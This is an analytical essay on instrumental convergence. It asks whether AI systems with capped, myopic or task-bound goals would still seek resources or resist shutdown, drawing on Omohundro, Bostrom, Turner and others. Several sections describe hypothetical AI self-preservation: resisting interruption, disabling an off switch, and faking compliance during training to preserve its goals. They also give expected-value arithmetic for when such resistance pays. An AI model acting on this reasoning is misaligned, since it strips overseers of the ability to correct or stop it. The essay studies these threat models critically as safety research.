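# Do power-seeking conclusions hold across the goals AI systems are likely to have?

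## What the claim says and what "most goals" can mean

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. Survival, money, energy and computing power are the usual examples of things that help with many final goals. The claim matters to the study of AI risk because it seems to let people predict that a capable AI system would gather resources and resist shutdown, even if they don't know its final goals. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since 2008 about whether that prediction is sound, and much of the argument depends on which goals AI systems are likely to have.

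Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money is an example. One person may want to sail round the world, another to bring up four children, and another to finish a history of Portuguese tiles, but each would probably be glad of an extra thousand pounds. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, also use the example of money, and add that a person under physical restraint can pursue hardly any goal and so has little power. Survival is also a form of power. As Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a destroyed agent has only one option left, which is to do nothing.

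Power has to be defined independently of what the agent wants, or the claim becomes trivial. If "power" just means the ability to pursue one's own ends with no drawbacks, then power is useful by definition, and Gallow remarks in *Instrumental Divergence* that birthday candles with no drawbacks are useful in exactly the same sense. If power is defined by the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, the claim could be false. Having more options can make other people resentful, and the options take longer to consider, so a rational agent might decline them.

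The idea doesn't require an urge for power, either. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), whose wording of the thesis later authors still quote, compares seeking power to filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to file, but people do it because not filing brings trouble that would get in the way of other things they want.

It is less obvious what it takes for a neural network to have a goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) propose in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that a system has goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They leave open how far existing networks fit this description. Gallow asks why smart technology would want anything at all, then assumes for the sake of argument that it does. Most of the dispute proceeds on the same assumption.

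### Useful, pursued, pursued to the end

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pulls apart three claims that writers often run together. The usefulness claim is that power would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals. The pursuit claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would actually go after it. The disempowerment claim is that they would go after it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. (His own labels are Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.)

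There can be a large gap between what would help an agent and what it will pursue, as the example of money shows. Gallow says that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway. Thorstad adds that agents have several goals at once. He has plenty of use for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He does want his monthly salary, so the pursuit claim is true of him for about that much money, but it does not extend to robbing a bank, let alone to seeking world domination.

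A common reply is that a superintelligent AI could acquire power so easily that it would pursue power whenever power was useful. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks of acquiring power small is assuming something about the agent's goals. That seems right for drawbacks such as harm to bystanders. It is less convincing for wasted time and the risk of failure, which are drawbacks for a great many goals and shrink as ability grows. Greater capability therefore probably closes some of the gap between power being useful to an AI and the AI pursuing it, but nobody can work out how much by reasoning alone.

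Published work often blurs these claims. Thorstad quotes three later definitions of instrumental convergence, by Bales and colleagues, Dung, and Ngo and Bales, which all state only that certain subgoals are useful for a wide variety of final goals. A proof that survival is useful for most goals would support the usefulness claim, but it would take further argument to show that an AI would decide to seize power.

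### Why "most" needs a goal distribution

"Most goals" is hard to define because there are infinitely many possible goals. Gallow proves that for any two available actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires make the first more rational and infinitely many others make the second more rational. This holds for staying alive and dying, and for hoarding resources and giving them away. Counting the goals on each side therefore can't show which action most goals favor.

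Calculating what share of an infinite collection of goals has some property requires weighting the goals. A goal distribution does this by assigning probabilities or weights to the final goals an AI might have, and the result depends on those weights. Turner and colleagues measure the power of a position by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a goal distribution, and they acknowledge that the measure is sensitive to the distribution. For example, if all the weight is on the goal of being in the shutdown state, shutdown is the most powerful position by this measure.

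One way to set the weights is to spread them over all conceivable goals. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assumes we know nothing about its desires. He represents a desire as a rule that assigns a number to every way the world might turn out, and treats Sia's as a random draw from all such rules. This approach is inspired by Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

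Tarsney turns the same ignorance into three conditions on the distribution:

- It treats outcomes alike, so that swapping which outcome gets which value never makes a goal more or less probable.
- It gives some probability to every region in the space of possible goals.
- It gives zero probability to complete indifference, since an agent that values every outcome equally has no goals to speak of.

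He then looks for results that hold under every distribution meeting these conditions, which spares him from having to defend any particular one.

However, people know something about the goals of a system they have built. Gallow himself notes that if engineers train Sia for a task, one might think she is likelier to want to do that task than any of the many other things she could want. He calls this concern fair and sets it aside, which is legitimate for his purposes, but the concern is a very large one.

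A different approach starts from a single goal. Turner and colleagues take one assignment of values to states, generate all the others that come from swapping the values around (a family they call an orbit), and ask what most of the family favours. For example, a household robot can end the evening switched off, having cleaned the kitchen, or having sorted the books. It first chooses between switching off and staying on, and if it stays on, it picks a chore. Its goal gives these outcomes the values 3, 1 and 0 in some order. Two of the six possible orders give the 3 to "off" and four give it to a chore, so staying on is best for two thirds of the family. With ten chores and eleven different values, the share is ten elevenths, because ten of the eleven outcomes that could have the top value require staying on.

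This count is finite and works for any starting goal. A random draw over conceivable goals gives all members of a family equal weight if its distribution treats outcomes alike. So if at least half of every such family favours staying on (ties aside), that distribution must also favour staying on or be neutral. Both approaches therefore assume symmetry between outcomes.

Thorstad doubts that we can infer much about any actual agent from the count. An agent acts on the goal it has, so if the robot puts the 3 on "off", it switches itself off, even though four rearrangements would have kept it running. Those rearrangements matter only if they are goals the robot could easily have ended up with. Turner and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, saying that their "most" counts every rearrangement equally even though some may be more likely in practice. They also note that designers usually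 try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that avoids rewarding bad kinds of power-seeking.

The robot example shows how much this matters. Suppose its makers train it to switch off when the work is done, and the training puts 70 per cent of the probability on the two arrangements with "off" at the top. The probability that its goal favours staying on then falls from two thirds to 30 per cent, even though the robot, the house and the chores are the same as before.

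For actual AI systems, then, "most goals" should mean most of the goals that real training produces, weighted by how likely training is to produce each one. Nobody has that distribution, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023) use a substitute in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Because training shapes the goals an agent learns, they define a training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions (rules that give a number to each state) under which the agent's behaviour in training was the best available.

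Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the training data perfectly. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

So training narrows the possible goals but leaves more than one. To calculate what share of the remaining goals lead to power-seeking, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent's goal is drawn uniformly at random from them and that the agent is far-sighted. They list both assumptions as simplifications for later work to relax. The first restores symmetry in situations that training never reached, and the second excludes one of the main kinds of goal that critics have in mind. A goal that training permits is also not necessarily one that training tends to produce, because two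 goals can fit the same training record while one is far easier to learn.

The trained share could equal or exceed the random one. Ngo and colleagues point out that many real tasks require acquiring resources, so training could keep reinforcing this behaviour until it became a goal in its own right. The argument from instrumental goals would then hardly be needed to explain why the system seeks resources.

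### Capped, myopic and task-bound goals

Critics of the power-seeking argument mostly suspect that training favours goals with limits. These are called "bounded goals", a term that covers three easily confused kinds of limit.

A capped goal is one whose value stops rising once the agent reaches a finite result, such as making one million paperclips. A myopic goal concerns only what happens within a short time, such as making as many paperclips as possible in the next minute. A task-bound goal concerns only completing the assigned task. In Gallow's example, Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. She doesn't need to hoard resources or develop advanced technology, and trying to would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

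A goal can have one of these limits without the others. The goal of making a million paperclips is capped but not myopic, because it has no deadline. An agent could spend a century on it, and would then have a reason to survive the century. The next-minute goal is myopic but has no cap. An AI system tasked with earning as much as possible for a pension fund over forty years has a goal that is task-bound but neither capped nor myopic. The milk errand looks myopic only because shops are usually open. If every shop closed for a month, Sia would still want to deliver the milk at the end of it.

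The distinctions matter because the limits undermine different parts of the argument. Bostrom's case for self-preservation assumes a final goal that "extends some way into the future", so it does not apply to a sufficiently myopic goal. Turner and colleagues show mathematically that if an agent cares only about the reward at the next step, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, then a move that keeps more options open is no more likely to be best than one that keeps fewer.

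Time also matters for task-bound goals. Stuart Russell points out that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead, and Ngo and colleagues observe that survival is then useful only for as long as it takes to fetch the coffee. They focus instead on what they call broadly-scoped goals, which apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations.

They also describe a case in which the time horizon alone changes what an agent does. A system in training understands its situation and has a goal that differs from the one its trainers reward. If it plans only for the moment, it acts on its own goal immediately, and training modifies it until it no longer does so. If it plans far ahead, it avoids modification by doing what the trainers reward, then acts on its own goal once training is over. Both versions favour the same action for its own sake, but only the far-sighted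 one has a reason to protect its goal from change.

As used here, a conclusion about power-seeking is "robust" if it still holds when we replace one plausible goal distribution with another. A claim about most goals allows odd exceptions, such as Gallow's example of an agent whose sole aim is to destroy itself. Tarsney demands a kind of robustness when he requires results to hold under every distribution that meets his conditions, but all of those distributions treat outcomes alike, and training does not. A harder test is to shift most of the weight from goals in general to myopic, capped, or task-bound goals and check how much of the conclusion still holds.

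The answer may differ for each of the three claims about power. An agent that wants a million paperclips and an agent that wants as many as possible both have a use for a working factory, so the usefulness claim applies well to both goals. But the first agent has no obvious use for a ten-thousandth factory.

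## 2008 to 2014: why resources and survival seemed useful for almost any goal

In March 2008 Steve Omohundro told an AI conference in Memphis that even a robot built only to play chess could be dangerous. He said it would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), the paper behind the talk, called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design.

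He expected them so widely because of an argument from economics. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up anywhere better. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that avoids all such losses behaves as if it gave each outcome a number and chose the action with the highest expected value. Omohundro thought that a system able to rewrite itself would look for and remove its own inconsistencies, and so come close to this ideal. It would then use whatever raised that expected value.

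Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, accepted that an AI could develop these drives but thought Omohundro needed further assumptions to show that it very likely would. The theorem shows that other agents can exploit an inconsistent agent, but not that they will do so often or that the agent will rebuild itself to prevent it. People are inconsistent, yet they rarely lose money over and over in the same way. An agent might also fear that rebuilding itself would destroy values it could not yet put into words.

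Bostrom similarly conceded in 2012 that an agent loses little by having some incoherent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker. His version of the argument requires only that an agent can recognise what would help it and act accordingly. We can therefore examine each supposedly useful thing separately, without first settling whether every AI becomes a perfect maximiser.

The chess example also depends on an unstated assumption that the goal has no cap or deadline. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, specified a robot rewarded for winning as many games as possible against good players, which gives it a reason to acquire resources first. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a person who instead cares most about winning the timed game in front of them. This person should not spend the time gathering resources to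 invest in better chess.

Three other goals help show what the argument depends on. One agent wants to prove a particular conjecture, however long it takes, which is a capped goal. Another wants to answer one question correctly within ten seconds, which is a myopic goal. A third wants to keep a forest alive for as long as possible, which is neither capped nor myopic.

### Energy

Almost everything an agent might do in the physical world takes energy. Omohundro listed space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) as resources that help with almost all goals. The theorem prover could use energy to run computers, and the forest keeper could use it to pump water or fly firefighting aircraft. But the question answerer needs only ten seconds of electricity, and more would not help it.

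Even the forest keeper, whose forest covers only so much ground, could use resources from far beyond it. Bostrom argued that an agent that cares only about what happens in one small volume of space would still have reason to harvest the rest of the universe. It could use the surplus to calculate better ways of managing its own region and to build stronger defences around it. Each extra unit of resources would help less than the last, but he expected the effort needed to get it to keep falling as well. The agent would need to build and launch only one successful self-copying space probe, and the copies would gather the remaining resources.

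Even an agent with a capped goal might always have a use for more resources. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to check that there really are 32, as long as it has no better use for the resources. The theorem prover could likewise keep rechecking its proof. However, the benefit of each check shrinks towards zero, so the agent will eventually stop if every check has some fixed downside that matters to it. Bostrom returned to capped goals in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

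The argument has limits for other goals as well. Bostrom says that agents without easy ways to gather resources, or without the technology to turn them into something useful, may often find that gathering them isn't worth the effort. An agent that starts late may also find that its rivals have already taken everything within reach.

The agent's patience matters too. Suppose a probe takes one unit of energy to launch and brings back three units ten years later. An agent that multiplies the value of a unit by 0.95 for each year of delay values the three units at about 1.8 now, so it launches the probe. An agent that multiplies by 0.8 values them at about 0.3, so it keeps the unit it has. This multiplier is called the agent's discount rate. An agent is myopic if its rate is near 0 and far-sighted if it is near 1.

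Postponing the whole project doesn't change either decision, because the agent discounts the investment and its return by the same additional factor. Bostrom argues from this that discounting alone would not make an expanding agent stop at some later date. He also recognises that an agent that discounts the future heavily enough may never invest at all.

### Computation

With more computing power, an agent can compare more plans for using its other resources, predict their results further ahead and think faster. Omohundro's chess robot would want more computing power to run its algorithms, and money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Since its goal gives weight only to chess, he concluded that it would have a motive to break into computers and rob banks.

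He made a similar case for efficiency. Discovering and installing a better algorithm takes resources only once, but the system benefits for the rest of its life, so it should do this early. The argument works well for the theorem prover, which may have decades of searching ahead of it, but not for the question answerer. A bigger computer would improve the question answerer's answer if it were already running, but the system can't buy and install one in ten seconds. A system can therefore have no reason to seek computing power that would be useful to have.

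Computing power helps the forest keeper forecast droughts and plan firebreaks, but eventually the forest will need more rangers rather than more forecasts. Bostrom also notes that an agent that can consult good experts may need less knowledge and intelligence of its own, and may even prefer to have less if maintaining them takes a lot of resources. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

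Bostrom says greater intelligence would be enormously valuable to an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence, and so to shape the whole future according to its preferences. This is a much narrower claim than that every agent wants to be as intelligent as possible.

### Survival

Omohundro (2016) gives a simple argument for survival in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. If your goal is to play good chess, you should try to stay on, because you can't play while you are turned off. He says his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding this.

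The argument works only if the goal concerns what happens in the world. A program might judge its actions only by how good its chosen move is in the current board position, and give no value to whether anyone plays the move or starts another game. Shutting the program down wouldn't make the move any worse, so it would have no reason to prevent shutdown. Omohundro's robot does have a reason, because it values winning games and will win fewer if someone unplugs it.

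The argument also needs the agent to be hard to replace. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* states the assumption that a sufficiently advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals. But software is easy to copy. Bostrom points out that for agents that can copy themselves exactly, preserving one particular body or program need not matter much, and it matters more that some agent with the same goal carries on.

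Omohundro agreed that copies make losing any one of them less serious, but he thought each copy would usually still try to preserve itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. This seems right for the forest keeper, because if its successor abandons the goal after eighty years, the forest may be gone before anyone can fix the problem.

The theorem prover has less reason to resist being replaced. Its goal is for a proof to be found, and a valid proof meets that goal equally well if someone else finds it. If its operators want to shut it down and install a faster prover, the change serves its goal, provided the new system will work on the same conjecture. The question answerer has a reason to keep running for ten seconds, unless another system is about to give the same answer.

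### Influence

Neither founding text treats influence over people separately, and Tarsney observes that the concept of power plays little explicit role in either. Influence becomes useful because people control much of what an agent might need, including power stations and computers, and can switch the agent off. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get resources from others. Bostrom adds that humans might be a threat to the agent and are certainly a physical resource.

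People can come into conflict even when their goals are compatible. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could be happy in a world of red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they have a reason to fight over it.

Of the three agents, the forest keeper has the most use for influence, since loggers, farmers and governments can all destroy its forest. The theorem prover might want to persuade a university to lend it a data centre. The question answerer doesn't need to persuade anyone, unless the person who asked is about to leave before hearing the answer.

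The downsides of seeking influence are harder to estimate, because people and other AI systems react to attempts to gain it. Bostrom admits that the presence of powerful rivals complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understands. An agent may also benefit from accepting limits. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would be willing to make deals with it. Omohundro similarly says that a criminal system might agree to add respect for the law to its goals to avoid prison.

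An agent can want influence without wanting to dominate anyone. Armstrong and colleagues found it plausible that most agents would be driven to gain extra power and resources, but said this is a problem only if they do so dangerously, for example at the cost of human lives. They considered it plausible but unproven that agents would act this dangerously. Omohundro thought that people could counter the drives by building systems with cooperative goals and creating laws to restrain them.

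### Why the exact weighting seemed not to matter

The informal argument is most persuasive when it makes a modest claim. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* argues that if you found a huge structure on another planet, with metal pipes for moving materials and superconducting cables for carrying energy, you would guess that intelligent beings had built it, even if you had no idea whether they were making cars or computers. You could guess this because energy and transport are useful for so many purposes.

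LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence* applies the same thought to a prediction. A highly capable player is about to begin an extremely complicated game and must choose once between gathering more resources later and never gathering any more. It seems safe to bet on the first option without knowing the player's plan, because few goals would benefit from ruling out more resources even when they are easy to get and badly needed.

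Some goals would. An agent might value leaving the world untouched, for instance. But the usual exceptions are goals like answering the question within ten seconds, for which extra resources are merely irrelevant. Making energy useless on average would take a goal distribution with practically all its weight on goals that have no use for more energy, or enough weight on goals that energy harms to cancel the benefits to the rest. No reasonable distribution looks like that, so a defender of the argument can say that energy is useful without knowing the exact weights. (Tarsney, who later gave this idea a formal treatment, concedes that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to suppose that general-purpose resources help with *any* end.)

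Even if power is useful for almost any goal, human behaviour makes it harder to predict that AI systems will seek it. Armstrong and colleagues point out that many people reject high-powered careers, and that an AI could in principle have any motivation a human has. One reader replied in the comments that people have short working lives and discount the future heavily, which most AI systems need not do. Another said that giving up something useful to enjoy something you value for its own sake is no evidence against its usefulness. Both replies are reasonable reasons to think power is useful, but they don't show how often an agent would choose it over something else.

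The weights matter again as soon as gaining resources requires giving something up. Suppose 90 per cent of the weight is on goals like the ten-second answer and 10 per cent is on goals like preserving the forest. If someone offers each agent a free power station, the forest keepers accept and the question answerers don't care either way. If accepting takes one second of paperwork, the forest keepers still accept, but the question answerers, whose goals carry 90 per cent of the weight, now have a reason to refuse.

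More ambitious kinds of power are far harder to get. Grace says that controlling the universe would help even with her hopes for a good romance if she could simply have it, but that getting it would take so much effort and so many resources that the idea is laughable. She agrees that taking over would probably be easier for an advanced AI than for her. How much easier is an empirical question, and a takeover would have to be much easier before it became the best way to pursue most goals. Bostrom's self-copying probes belong to a future in which expansion already takes very few resources, and he doesn't estimate what it would take for an agent to get there.

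## 2014 to 2019: limited tasks that can still reward resources and resistance

One answer to the power-seeking argument is to give an AI a limited goal. An agent whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more steel, so its makers could instead set a goal of one million and expect it to stop there. Bostrom considered this proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014) and argued that it would not make the agent safe.

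### The doubt that remains

John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes Bostrom's reply, which extends his 2012 example of an agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. An agent can only learn that it has made a million paperclips from its cameras, counters and memory, and any of these can fail. If it reasons well, it will never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. So it should keep making paperclips, "all appearances notwithstanding", because each extra one makes a shortfall slightly less likely. Bostrom also imagines the agent building a huge computer to look for obscure ways it might have failed. Asking for a range, say between 800,000 and 1.5 million, doesn't help, since the agent can still doubt whether the total is within it.

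Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates the same problem with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron before 1 pm. The broomstick's goal has the value 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by then, and 0 otherwise. This goal has a cap and a deadline, and it concerns one small place. But the broomstick's cameras or memory may be faulty, so it is never completely sure that the cauldron is full. Another bucket of water always raises the probability a little, so the broomstick keeps pouring and floods the workshop.

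A reader of *Superintelligence 12*, an online guide to Bostrom's chapter, objected that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimising. That bill gives developers a good reason to find and fix the fault in a small system. This safeguard is weaker if the system behaves sensibly while resources are expensive and starts checking endlessly only when they become almost free.

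### How much a cap leaves to gain

We can put numbers on the doubt. Suppose an agent values a finished batch of paperclips at 1 and anything else at 0, so that the value of a plan is simply its chance of success. The agent has made the batch and is 0.999 sure of it. With an extra computer and a better camera it could find and repair most of the remaining mistakes, which would raise the figure to 0.9999. (The repairs matter. Checking that could never change what the agent does next would add nothing to its chance of success.)

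The extra resources are worth 0.0009 to the agent, so it takes them if doing so has no downside and declines them if the downside is greater than that. An agent that cares only about the batch doesn't care about money or electricity as such, so the downside has to be a threat to the batch or something its designers have written into the goal. For example, if there is a one in 500 (0.002) chance that the delivery lorry will crash into the finished paperclips, the agent should not buy the new computer.

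The value of each further check also shrinks quickly. If every check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, the first is worth 0.0009, the second 0.00009 and the third 0.000009, and all possible checks together are worth less than 0.001. If each check also has a fixed downside of 0.0001, the agent makes one and stops. It would therefore keep checking forever only if it had no other goal that competed for the resources and could get them with practically no risk to the finished task. A very capable system might meet the second condition.

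An agent pursuing a tiny gain can still do great damage. If resources were free, it would take a whole planet's worth for a gain of 0.0009, because its goal gives it no reason to leave anything for anyone else. But the smaller the gain, the more easily some other consideration would stop the agent, and 0.0009 is very easy to outweigh.

An agent might instead have a hard task, such as curing a disease. A cure has value 1 and every other outcome has value 0, so this goal is capped like the paperclip agent's, and a second cure adds nothing. The agent has a 0.10 chance of success with its current computers and a 0.40 chance with ten times the computation. The extra computers are therefore worth 0.30, over 300 times as much as they were to the paperclip agent.

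That is enough to justify serious risks. If trying to get the computers might ruin the whole project, the attempt is still worth making as long as the risk of ruin is below 75 per cent. At 75 per cent, the agent would have a one in four chance of continuing with 0.40, which works out to the same 0.10 it has already. The paperclip agent should refuse the same gamble if the risk is above about 0.09 per cent.

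With a cap, an agent can gain at most one minus its current chance of success from any further step. That maximum is 0.001 for the finished paperclips and 0.90 for the disease. A cap therefore leaves little to gain on easy tasks but much more on ambitious ones, which are a large part of why people want advanced AI. The argument is weakest in Bostrom's case of residual doubt, where the agent has almost certainly finished its task.

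A cap also has to be small to be of much use. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that wants only a few solar systems' worth of resources. It would still have to start on Earth, and the most straightforward way to reach the rest would use up the Earth's resources and leave the planet uninhabitable. The AI could get everything it wants without killing anybody, but if it doesn't care about people, it might not go to the trouble. This seems right for a goal of that size, but the argument doesn't apply to a goal that a single warehouse could satisfy.

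For goals of the warehouse kind, people could give the AI what it wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes this so that AI systems don't have to do anything subversive to get it. In terms of the rule, developers would raise the AI's chance of success themselves, leaving it little to gain by taking more. Redwood Research points out that an AI may also have the goal of disempowering its developers, in which case meeting its easily satisfied goals would leave it free to concentrate on that one.

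### What the different limits remove

The most detailed work on limited goals in these years concerned "task-directed" AI. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (artificial general intelligence), distinguishes an AI that carries out short-term goals for its users from a "sovereign", Bostrom's term for one that makes its own long-term plans. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why a task-directed AI might be safer. It can ask its users questions before and during the work, and it needs only enough ability for the task. It might also be easier to explain "cure cancer", including not killing the patients, than to describe everything people value. The hope was that building a task-directed AI would turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one.

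Arbital, though, defines a task as something the AI can complete as fully as possible with limited space, time and effort. Curing cancer has a clear finishing point, but it doesn't obviously qualify, because nobody knows how much effort it takes and more effort keeps improving the odds until a cure is found. To limit effort, designers have to add something besides the cap.

If a goal has a deadline, resources that arrive too late can't help achieve it. Checking the cauldron after 1 pm can't change whether it was full at 1 pm. Gallow's milk errand has no such cutoff. The goal is to deliver the milk as soon as possible, so an agent that has delivered it could still doubt that the carton contained milk and go back for another. Before a deadline, however, the agent may have more reason to acquire resources quickly. An agent is less likely to find a cure by Friday than within ten years, so with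 the Friday deadline it has more to gain from any computers it could get by Thursday.

Designers can limit the scope of a goal by restricting what counts as success or by restricting the means a system may use. The broomstick's goal concerns only one cauldron, but it could still fetch water from anywhere. Allowing it only one bucket and one well would prevent this, and readers of the guide to Bostrom's chapter suggested similar limits on computing time, energy and area. The limits also have to apply inside the system. Arbital's *Limited AGI* calls for an AI that tries to do only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organisation. Otherwise, a part of the broomstick that manages memory might try to maximise its efficiency, even though the broomstick as a whole has modest aims.

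Under a cap, one full cauldron is as good as ten, but the agent can still prefer a 0.9999 chance of one full cauldron to a 0.999 chance. An agent with a satisficing rule instead accepts any plan above a set standard, such as a 0.95 chance, so it has no reason to prefer the 0.9999 plan to the 0.999 one. According to Arbital, this finally makes filling the cauldron a proper task, because there is no endless series of ever more laborious plans that each count as better than the last.

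But the rule only lets the agent stop early, without forbidding excess. Flooding the workshop also fills the cauldron with more than 0.95 probability, so that plan satisfies the rule too. Bostrom responded similarly to the proposal of a probability threshold, arguing that nothing guarantees the AI will reach 95 per cent by a method that a human would find natural. Danaher, who reports this argument, admits that he doesn't know what to make of so many remote possibilities. Turner later proved theorems that cover satisficers as well as maximisers.

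When a task is hard, a satisficing rule can even make extra resources a requirement rather than just an advantage. Suppose the standard for the disease is a 0.35 chance of a cure. The agent's present computers give it only a 0.10 chance, so the only acceptable plan is the one that obtains ten times as many computers. To avoid this, designers would have to lower the standard to 0.10 or less and accept a 90 percent chance of failure.

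A satisficer may also build something that isn't a satisficer. Arbital's *Mild optimization* uses the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink, and points out that replacing itself with a maximiser is probably a good enough way for the AI to get the car painted. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *Can we just make it lazy?* with a lazy person who finds an easy way to create a much harder-working mind and hands over all the work. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* they grant that training could produce a language model that acts like a lazy person and resists some temptations to build such a servant, but they doubt that the laziness would be robust.

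So satisficing doesn't rule out a dangerous successor, but how likely one is depends on how the agent chooses among acceptable plans. If it takes the first one it finds and the car is next to a tin of pink paint, it will probably just paint the car. It would be unlikely to think of designing a superhuman successor first unless doing so became about as easy as picking up a brush. Later work has tried to design agents around satisficing from the start. The SatisfIA project, for example, studies AI systems that pursue an aspiration instead of the largest possible result.

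The paperclip example had no penalty on effort or side effects. If the goal included one that subtracted 0.01 for each extra data centre, the paperclip agent wouldn't want even one. But the agent working on the disease gains 0.30 from its extra computation, so it would still benefit if that required 29 data centres. A penalty large enough to deter it would also deter it from using those computers when people would be happy to provide them.

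Designers also need to measure side effects correctly. One reader of the guide to Bostrom's chapter proposed asking for ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world", and argued that an AI unable to understand this couldn't understand "ten paperclips" either. This reasonably answers the worry that an AI would take its orders too literally, but designers still have to get the AI to care about the whole request. Arbital adds that an agent which tries as hard as it can to reduce its impact will search for strange plans that lower the measured impact slightly further. Any flaw in the measure is then likely to matter.

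Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits how hard the agent searches. It starts with a set of trusted actions, such as those a human worker might take, each with its usual probability. It ranks them by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top 1 per cent, for example, and picks one of those at random according to their usual probabilities. No action can be more than 100 times as likely as it was in the trusted set. If a worker would choose a disastrous action one time in a million, the quantilizer would choose one at most one time in 10,000, even if it ranked every disastrous action at the top.

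Arbital describes a version that compares outcomes with what would happen if the agent did nothing. The main advantage it sees is that a quantilizer, unlike a satisficer, is not indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a maximiser. But a quantilizer is less suited to ambitious tasks. If only one in a billion ordinary actions would lead to a cure, the quantilizer has at most a one in ten million chance of choosing one. Arbital objects more generally that a quantilizer would fall short of any long-run success that is currently very improbable.

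Arbital recommends combining these limits. It suggests that an agent that optimises mildly, pays a penalty for its impact and has a "small, clearly achievable goal" would paint the car and stop. The last condition alone removes much of the incentive to acquire resources, since the agent's chance of achieving such a goal is close to 1 before it acquires anything.

### Why a limited agent might resist interruption

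The broomstick in the cartoon also resists being stopped. When Mickey tries to destroy it, it repairs itself and builds helpers that keep pouring water. The same arithmetic can explain this if the agent's current chance of success includes the chance that somebody will interrupt it.

Before the paperclip agent has made anything, it has a 0.999 probability of finishing the batch if people leave it alone. If they are about to switch it off and nobody else will make the paperclips, the probability is zero. Preventing the shutdown is worth 0.999 to the agent, even though the task is capped and easy. Once the batch is finished, a shutdown would prevent only its remaining checks, which are worth less than 0.001. An easy task can therefore give an agent a strong reason to resist interruption before it finishes the work and hardly any reason afterward.

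The agent working on the disease would lose less from a guaranteed shutdown, because its chance of success is at most 0.40. But it may work for years, giving its operators many opportunities to change their minds. If it has the extra computers and expects a 20 per cent chance of being switched off before it finishes, its overall chance of success is 0.32. Disabling the switch would raise this to 0.40. As with the lorry, the attempt might go wrong, and an agent may care about things besides its task.

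A deadline removes an agent's incentive to resist shutdown only once the deadline has passed. A satisficing rule, which lets the agent accept any plan that is likely enough to succeed, helps if shutdown is unlikely. If the paperclip agent requires a 0.95 chance of success and the chance of shutdown is 3 per cent, it can accept a plan that leaves the switch alone, because that plan still has about a 0.97 chance of succeeding. If the chance of shutdown is 10 per cent, the chance of success drops to 0.90, and no plan that leaves the switch alone meets the standard.

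Designers could instead count an interruption as a success, giving the value 1 whether the agent finishes its task or stops when told to. This removes the reason to resist but creates a reason to provoke a shutdown. The agent working on the disease would get 1 for certain by annoying its operators into stopping it, but would have only a 0.40 chance of getting 1 by doing its job. To remove both incentives, designers would have to make the value of an interruption equal to the value the agent could otherwise expect, which changes as the work goes on.

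### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler questioned whether anybody needs to build such an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that advanced AI could be a growing collection of services, each of which does a particular kind of job. A translation system, one of his examples, takes in a text, outputs a translation, and is finished. It may need superhuman knowledge of the world to do this well, but that knowledge doesn't give it a reason to make plans about the world.

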